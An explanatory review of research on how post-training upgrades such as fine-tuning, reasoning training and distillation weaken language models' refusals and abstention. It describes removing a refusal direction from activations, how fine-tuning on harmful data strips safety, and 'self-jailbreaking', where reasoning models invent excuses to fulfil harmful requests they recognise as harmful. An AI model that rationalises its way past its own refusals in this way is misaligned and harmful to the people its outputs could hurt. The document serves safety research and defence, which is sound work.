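# Which capability upgrades weaken a language model's refusals and honesty

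## Refusal, honesty and what counts as breaking them

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it to do two things that text prediction alone does not reliably produce. The first is refusal, which means declining a request when fulfilling it would do harm. The second is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" when neither the model's knowledge nor the material it has been given supports an answer. Abstention is the part of honesty that researchers can measure most easily. Honesty more broadly means asserting only what the model has grounds for, including claims about its own knowledge and actions.

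Developers change most models after safety training. They may train a model to reason at length, copy its abilities into a smaller one, connect it to images or tools, or store its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision to save memory. An upgrade is any change after safety training that adds ability or lowers cost. Upgrades are not intended to alter refusals, but they often change both refusals and abstentions.

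### How training installs the two behaviours

The training stages of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, are unusually easy to study because its developers released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage that lets the model take in longer inputs. These stages produce a base model, which can write fluently but refuses unreliably. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller Olmo 3 base model fulfilled 39.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, compared with 3.9% for the finished chat version.

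Three more training stages separate those two figures. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training, here direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems and rewards attempts whose final answer a program can confirm. Little of the data in these stages is about safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets in the mixture, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or about 0.5% and 1.5%.

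A refusal example in SFT is a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. Trainers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model itself generates three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, plus one more refusal forced by a system instruction. Preference training can then treat a refusal as the better answer to a harmful request and the worse answer to a harmless one.

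Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training in which a small Qwen3 model wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt. The developers dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because such a prompt offers no contrast to learn from. They also tracked how often the model refused, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

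Models learn to abstain through similar methods with different data. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly: a model should abstain fully if any of three scores is zero. The scores are whether the question has an answer, *a*(*x*), how confident the model is in its reply, *c*(*x*, *y*), and how well the request and reply fit human values, *h*(*x*, *y*). Using "abstention" only for answerability and confidence, and "refusal" for harm, makes it possible to see when one fails and the other doesn't.

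The most common SFT method is to find the questions a model gets wrong, replace its answers with "I don't know", and train on the result. This works, but several studies in the survey found that it also makes models decline questions they could have answered. Preference training can correct some of this. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses three reward levels, for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) starts with SFT on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, then uses reinforcement learning.

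Before an upgrade, most recent chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, but they abstain inconsistently when a question is unanswerable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites large recent evaluations that found poor abstention across many kinds of unanswerable question, and notes that fine-tuning can weaken it further.

### Two kinds of upgrade

Some upgrades alter the weights. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Reasoning training gets a model to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Agent training rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program. An image encoder turns pictures into signals the language model can process, and adding one usually involves more training to fit the parts together. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which adds a small rounding error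 to every weight, and in its basic form it involves no training.

Other upgrades change how the model is used without changing its weights. A user might turn on an optional reasoning trace, an application might offer the model tools (programs it can call, such as a search engine or a mail client), or the input might grow from a short question to a long document.

This division limits the possible causes. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals of harmful tasks fell in all eight models tested when they were offered tools. The models' weights were unchanged, so training cannot have erased anything, and the cause must lie in how the same weights process a different input. The cause is harder to identify in a reasoning model. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models given harmless training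 in mathematics or code fulfilled far more harmful requests than the chat models they came from, but their weights had changed and they also produced a long trace before answering. Latif and colleagues could isolate the effect of the trace in Qwen3 models, where it can be switched on or off.

Whether a change counts as an upgrade also depends on the order of the training stages. Olmo 3 gained the ability to handle long inputs before any safety training, including refusal training. A developer who extends the input length of a finished chat model does so after refusal training, and risks weakening the model's refusals.

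### Why an unrelated change can weaken refusal

The early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass on ordinary public data. Both models trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers, and Llama also trained on LLaVA-Instruct, together with an image encoder. The paper tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the unsafe rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

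| Model | Harmless training data | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, with images | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Deliberate attacks still did far more damage than fine-tuning by customers with no bad intent. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%.

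Later work confirmed the effect but found that it depends on the training data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models. They counted refusal as weakened when the unsafe rate rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the runs. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Among the LoRA runs on the seven models of the main comparison, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusal. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose unsafe rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

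*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and its unsafe rate never passed 1.4%. The most likely reason for the conflict is the training recipe, given how much learning rate and batch size mattered in 2023. Chance also plays a part. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and results for the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence about how a type of data affects safety.

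Training a model to follow ordinary instructions can affect its refusals partly because refusal occupies very little of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful instructions. Most of the model's safety depends on those openings. The base version, which had no safety training, gave unsafe replies 68.6% of the time. Forcing its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that rate to 2.1%. Conversely, when the first few tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

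To locate the change that safety training had made, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared, token by token, what the safety-trained and base models would predict next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

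Here *x* is the request and *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the answer up to token *k*. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. The training methods help produce this pattern. People who write SFT examples do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once those reliably open with a refusal, they rarely contain the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise.

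Fine-tuning presses on exactly this spot. It lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is largest wherever the model gives the training answer a low probability. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on 100 harmful answers, the loss and its gradient were greatest at the opening tokens, and the unsafe rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. That run used harmful data, and the extension to harmless data is an argument by analogy: instruction sets teach a model to open with a direct answer, whatever the question. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) looks into a narrower route. It trains models to answer harmless requests that they used to refuse, and examines when the new willingness carries over to harmful ones.

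Refusal is just as compact inside the model. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, at a fixed position after the request, and subtracted:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

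"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" removes the refusal direction *r* by replacing every activation *x* with *x* − r̂(r̂ᵀ*x*), where r̂ is *r* scaled to length one. Across 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing *r* largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. An upgrade can therefore weaken refusals by shifting activations modestly along this one direction.

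More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions, sets of the form Σλᵢ*b*ᵢ with every λᵢ ≥ 0, in which each direction controls refusal. They also found separate directions that work independently of one another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 types of declining, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many were only loosely related, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the refusal rate stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. An upgrade could therefore remove a model's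 refusals of harmful requests but leave some of its abstention intact.

The simple picture of a single refusal direction still works fairly well for tracking upgrades. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, scored 18 modified models by how closely their activations on harmful prompts aligned with the original model's refusal direction. The score correlated with measured safety at 0.934, though one Llama variant behaved much worse than expected from its score.

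A model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the request and the reply. At the end of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the markers they group by whether the model is about to refuse. To show that the two are separate, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

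Cao and colleagues used the same two positions to find out what harmless fine-tuning damages. On each original model they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, all 138 models kept between 0.97 and 1.13 of the original separation, even one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply begins, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38, against 0.87 in the others. The probe did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the weakened models kept 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 before the reply. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Even so, simply forgetting what is harmful now looks like a poor explanation for the weakened refusals.

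The same split between recognising harm and refusing appears after different upgrades. The reasoning models Yong and Bach tested labelled 95 to 99% of a set of harmful prompts as unsafe when asked, but fulfilled most of them. When models had tools available, Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect harmfulness from the activations, but the signal had to be much stronger before the models refused. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal were almost at right angles (cosine 0.16) in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Asking a model whether a request is harmful therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will refuse the request.

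### Measuring the change

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, under a stated set of prompts and a stated judge. Latif and colleagues write *h*(*x*, *y*) = 1 when reply *y* gives substantive help with harmful request *x*, and 0 otherwise, so that with one reply to each of *n* requests

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i).$$

Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model says it has no answer. It needs to be reported with the share of questions the model could have answered but met with "I don't know". Either rate in such a pair is easy to improve by making the other worse.

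For an upgrade the natural quantity is the paired shift, the change in a rate when the same prompts go to the model before and after. If *b* requests go from refused to fulfilled and *c* go from fulfilled to refused, the shift in the unsafe rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Suppose a developer runs 100 harmful prompts on both versions:

| | Refused after | Fulfilled after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
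| **Fulfilled before** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The unsafe rate is 20% both before and after the change, and the paired shift is zero. But 24 labels have flipped. Twelve requests that got safe answers when the developer tested them now get harmful ones, and another 12 that got harmful answers are now refused. If the new harmful answers concern weapons and the new refusals concern rude jokes, the model has become more dangerous even though its unsafe rate is the same. Storing weights in 8 bits can cause changes like these that the overall rate doesn't show.

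Some flips come from chance rather than the upgrade, because most models choose their words partly at random. Two runs of the same unchanged model will also disagree on some prompts, so a careful tester measures that disagreement first. Flips also make the shift less certain. With 24 flips in 100 prompts, the shift's standard error is √24/100, or about 5 percentage points, so the number of prompts a re-test needs depends on the number of flips.

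The labels are sometimes wrong, because the judge is nearly always another language model. Cao and colleagues had two judges label every reply. The judges agreed on 98.7% of replies after LoRA training but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, so the labels were less consistent for the models whose refusals had weakened most. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 replies, and its mistakes tended to be replies wrongly labelled as refusals. Unsafe rates from different judges are not interchangeable, and a change of two or three percentage points means little if the judge also changed.

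A harmless reply is not necessarily a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi replies that a judge had rated non-harmful, drawn from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while another 51.5% deflected over the language or failed to produce a usable answer. An upgrade that makes a model ramble until it reaches its length limit can likewise lower the unsafe rate without adding refusals. Latif and colleagues guard against this by computing the unsafe rate of final answers only over replies that contain a final answer, and by reporting how many replies do.

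## Distillation: training on another model's answers

Distillation gives a student model some of a teacher model's ability. Developers use it to get a large model's skills at a small model's running cost, or to add a skill such as long reasoning to an existing chat model. Usually both models already refuse harmful requests, but the student often stops refusing them after distillation, even when every training example is harmless.

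### Copying answers and matching probabilities

In the simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes an answer to each prompt, with or without a reasoning trace, and SFT trains the student on that text. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even with a commercial model with closed internals. The student gets one answer per prompt and learns nothing about the alternatives the teacher might have written.

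The other form copies the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher puts 60% on one word and 30% on another, the student learns both numbers. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, train on a mixture of the two signals:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}$$

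Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the dataset's answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's token probabilities. The weight α is 0.5, so the two terms count equally.

Both forms compare the models only on the prompts in the training set. If that set contains no harmful requests, the loss doesn't include the teacher's refusals, however reliable they are. The student is trained on thousands of direct answers, and no term in the loss preserves the opening tokens and activation directions that its own refusals depend on.

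### Self-jailbreaking

The largest losses come from training on reasoning. Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models trained on mathematics, science or code.

| Reasoning model | Size (parameters) | Starting model | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three models) | 7, 14 and 32 billion | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | 7 billion | Qwen | SFT |
| R1-Distilled-Llama | 8 billion | Llama-3.1 | SFT |
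| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | Phi-4-mini | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Qwen3 | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 1.5 billion | R1-Distilled-Qwen | Reinforcement learning |
| UniReason-Qwen3-RL | 14 billion | Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning |

The test was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful prompts. Each model wrote a trace of up to 500 tokens and then an answer, and GPT-5 scored only the answer, from 1 to 5. Any score above 1 counted as unsafe, even though a 2 meant a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. Unsafe rates were under 5% for the starting models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The low threshold makes these figures look worse than those from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, which counted only 5s, but the same threshold applied before and after training.

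In their traces, the models often make up an excuse for helping that the user never gave. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. In other traces, the model decides that the question is hypothetical, or meant for a story or for teaching. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model plays on itself a trick that a user would normally play on it. The 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 contain none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so s1.1 did not copy them from those examples.

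When asked, the models still labelled 95 to 99% of these prompts unsafe, so ignorance of the harm does not explain the unsafe replies. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace itself correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. But self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in only 20 to 60% of the unsafe replies, depending on the model. The activations of s1.1-7B suggest another explanation for the rest.

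Yong and Bach computed two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was made, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The compliance direction was the difference between the model's activations when a system prompt told it always to help and when one told it always to decline, on borderline questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. For perceived harmfulness, they used system prompts that pushed the model towards labelling questions safe or unsafe. On StrongREJECT prompts, the original model's activations lay far to the refusing side of the compliance direction, while those of s1.1-7B lay far to the complying side. They measured the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the trace began, so reasoning training had already made the model more inclined to answer before it wrote anything.

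The reasoning trace then makes the model even more likely to comply. In 102 hand-labelled cases, the researchers stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and regenerated that sentence until the judge no longer flagged it, keeping all the earlier text. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after the self-jailbreaking sentence restored many of the refusals.

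Yong and Bach repaired the model with only 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful or sensitive requests with reasoning about safety rules. They mixed the examples into the s1.1 data and retrained from the original Qwen model. The unsafe rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the mathematics and science tests. The same method cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. The repair was less effective against deliberate tricks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the Qwen model's unsafe rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. More examples of the same kind would not have helped much, since a comparison model trained on all of STAR-1 did only slightly better than the repaired Llama.

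In about 37% of its safe replies, the repaired model still wrote a self-jailbreaking excuse in its reasoning trace but then refused. Its compliance score had dropped, which suggests that the 50 examples reduced its general tendency to comply more than they reduced the excuses.

Training can also produce this result without copying a teacher's text. UniReason was trained with reinforcement learning alone and still self-jailbreaks. Nemotron's last stage was also reinforcement learning, but it started from a distilled model, so we can't separate the effects of the two methods in that model. Matched comparisons of SFT and RLVR on the same starting model are needed to show which weakens refusals more.

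### Ordinary distillation and the chat template

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains no reasoning traces. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three pairs of chat models, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and students of 2 to 3 billion. They used Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions that had weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 in 2023. They ran each distillation twice, once with the chat template (the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins) and once with the same text under plain headings. They tested every student in the chat format on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

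| Student | Test | Unsafe rate before | After, plain format | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

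The chat template weakened refusals more in every row. Some of the gaps are no bigger than the variation Cao and colleagues saw between repeated fine-tuning runs, but Gemma's rise of 35 points on SORRY-Bench and Llama's rise of 28 on HarmBench are too large to be explained that way. Llama's 29.8% after plain-format training looks like an outlier. The same format left Llama at 12.6%, almost where it began, when the divergence was computed in the opposite direction, from student to teacher.

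The internal measurements mostly agree. After plain-format distillation, the students' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals. After chat-format distillation, the similarity fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Gemma's separation between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction also halved. Llama's separation shrank by only a tenth, although its HarmBench rate rose the most, so the size of the internal shift does not reliably predict how much refusal weakens.

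Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format. But in their own cross-tests, the plain-trained students also got worse when harmful SORRY-Bench requests arrived in the plain format. Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0%, Llama's from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Much of the damage seems to appear in the format used in training, so after plain-format training an ordinary chat user won't encounter it, but anyone who runs the weights directly can. Plain-format training also gives up much of the gain in ability, as scored by overlap with reference answers. Mixing the formats half and half kept nearly all of that gain in Gemma but still produced a SORRY-Bench rate of 38.9%.

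Plain SFT on Dolly in the chat format, with no teacher, gave SORRY-Bench rates of 53.2% for Gemma, 28.7% for Llama and 41.7% for Qwen, close to the distilled figures. On that test, ordinary distillation seems to act like any other fine-tuning on harmless data. On HarmBench, however, rates were higher after distillation than after SFT for Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%), and about level for Qwen. The runs with mixed templates are also hard to explain as ordinary fine-tuning. When the student used the chat template and the teacher the plain one, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose only to 18.3%, even though half of the training loss still came from SFT on chat-formatted Dolly. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most, but in their data a mismatch in either direction removed nearly all of the safety loss. Perhaps a teacher using a different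 format limits the student's drift, but nobody has tested this.

### A weakened teacher

The teachers discussed so far could refuse harmful requests. If a teacher has lost that ability, a student trained on its answers can lose it too, even if the answers contain nothing harmful. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that appear unrelated to the trait.

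König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a teacher model's weakened refusals carry over to a student trained on its answers to harmless prompts. They weakened refusals in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by adding the refusal direction, multiplied by a negative number α, to the models' activations. Each weakened teacher answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They trained a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

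| α | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To compare the two families, König and colleagues divide the student's loss by the teacher's:

$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{U_{\text{student}}(\alpha) - U_{\text{student}}(0)}{U_{\text{teacher}}(\alpha) - U_{\text{teacher}}(0)}$$

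where *U* is the unsafe rate. A τ of 0 means that nothing passed on and 1 means that everything did. At the strongest setting τ was 0.32 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen2.5 students lost ground steadily.

In the controls, training a model on its own unaltered answers to harmless prompts added one or two unsafe replies per 100, far fewer than training on Dolly added for the students in the template experiments. Harmless text seems to do little damage when the model could have written it itself.

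It is less certain that the signal was hidden. Suppressing refusal might also make the teacher's harmless answers blunter, with fewer warnings, and a student could learn that from the visible text. The experiment also lacks a control in which the teacher is steered along a random direction, and 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs at the strongest setting were degenerate. Still, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students of steered teachers learn to imitate the steering vector itself, while students of teachers that were only prompted into a bias do not. That would explain how a refusal direction could pass to a student through answers on unrelated topics.

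Filtering the answers offers little protection. In *Mechanist* (2026), an unsafe teacher answered laboratory questions, a filter kept only the safe answers, and Qwen3.5-9B trained on those. It then gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory-safety questions with images, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% after training on a regular teacher's safe answers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a student trained on records of agent tasks also picked up its teacher's preference for an unsafe action, even though the tasks were safe and strict keyword filters had cleaned the records. Rewording doesn't reliably help either, since follow-up work reviewed in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found transfer through faithful paraphrases.

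König and colleagues expect the effect to be weak or absent when teacher and student come from different base models. A developer who distils from an outside model from the student's model family has the most reason to test the teacher's refusals before training.

### When a student inherits safety

A physics-style model by Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, helps to separate two things that a student can take from its teacher. Let *R* be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and *S* the probability that it refuses a harmful one. Then

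$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K,$$

where *K* measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart when it decides whether to answer. At a fixed *K*, more caution raises *S* and lowers *R*. Du and colleagues estimated *K* at about 3.5 for one model from published data. At that value a model could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of harmful ones, or refuse 95% and answer only 63%.

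Distillation changes *K* according to

$$K_{\text{after}} = K_{\text{before}} + B(\text{ordinary}) - B(\text{harmful}),$$

where *B* is the teacher's pull towards answering each kind of request. A teacher that answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones raises *K*. This assumes that the student learns from the teacher on both. With only harmless prompts in the data, the student receives the pull towards answering without the contrast, and if the pull spreads to harmful requests, it simply becomes more willing. The published data support the trade-off between *R* and *S*. The equation for distillation is so far only theory, as is the prediction that repeated distillation into ever smaller students can wipe out *K* altogether.

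Adding harmful requests to the training data can make the student model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three chat models on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini's unsafe rate was 3.1%. Training raised the rate from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change small enough to be chance.

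Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's subtler replies. A third of its replies were careful partial answers rather than flat refusals, such as a discussion of a disputed historical event or a way through a risky role-play. A small student may copy the engagement without the judgement behind it. Training on the simple refusals alone lowered the unsafe rate from its starting level to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, but Gemma's still rose to 12.0%. Clear refusals seem easier to learn than nuanced ones, though the smaller dataset may explain some of the improvement, because the researchers did not train on an equally small random sample for comparison.

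Training on a teacher's token probabilities, which carry more information than its answers alone, is not necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous study in which matching token probabilities reduced safety about 50% more than copying answers did. The template experiments only partly support this. In the chat format, adding a teacher's probabilities to SFT made the safety losses on HarmBench larger for Llama and Gemma but made little difference on SORRY-Bench. The SFT in these experiments also used answers from Dolly, not from a teacher, so the results do not directly compare the two forms of distillation.

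What may matter more is whose text the teacher corrects. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, let the student write its own replies to safety prompts, and at each position *l* pull its token probabilities *p* towards the teacher's, *q*:

$$\sum_{l} D_{KL}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)$$

The experiment used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text, so the student is never corrected on mistakes that only it would make. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safe explanations, refusals or educational articles. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary version of the same model.

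To test whether the models would stay safe after a further upgrade, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems after all of them had received the same conventional safety training. The average unsafe rate rose by 5.0 points for the distilled student and by 11.6 points for a student with only the conventional training. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shallowness of conventional safety training, which uses little data and changes the weights only modestly, so later training can easily overwrite it. The distilled student also averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for its teacher. The method worked for larger Llama students too.

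On-policy training also appears to reduce a model's abilities less. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that correcting a model's own attempts preserved its reasoning better than training it to imitate fixed safe answers.

### Honesty in distilled models

There is much less evidence on honesty, and most of it concerns wrong answers or expressed doubt, not abstention. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) improved distilled models' preference for true answers over common falsehoods by 1.6 to 6.1% on their log-odds measure. Their models had at most 1.2 billion parameters. They compared each student with its repaired version, not with its teacher, so how much distillation had reduced truthfulness remains unknown.

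There is reason to expect some loss. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) shows that matching a teacher's probabilities teaches the student less about facts the teacher is unsure of. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, the push towards the right token was about half as strong as in ordinary training on text. The student learns fewer of those facts, so it should abstain on more questions. The experiment did not test whether it does.

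Researchers disagree about whether a teacher's probabilities help a student to express doubt. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that training on these probabilities should reduce made-up answers, because a single written answer presents one continuation as certain. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that teachers made overconfident by reinforcement learning passed on both their overconfidence and made-up answers to knowledge questions. Both papers could be right if the result depends on the teacher, since its probabilities can convey doubt only where it is uncertain.

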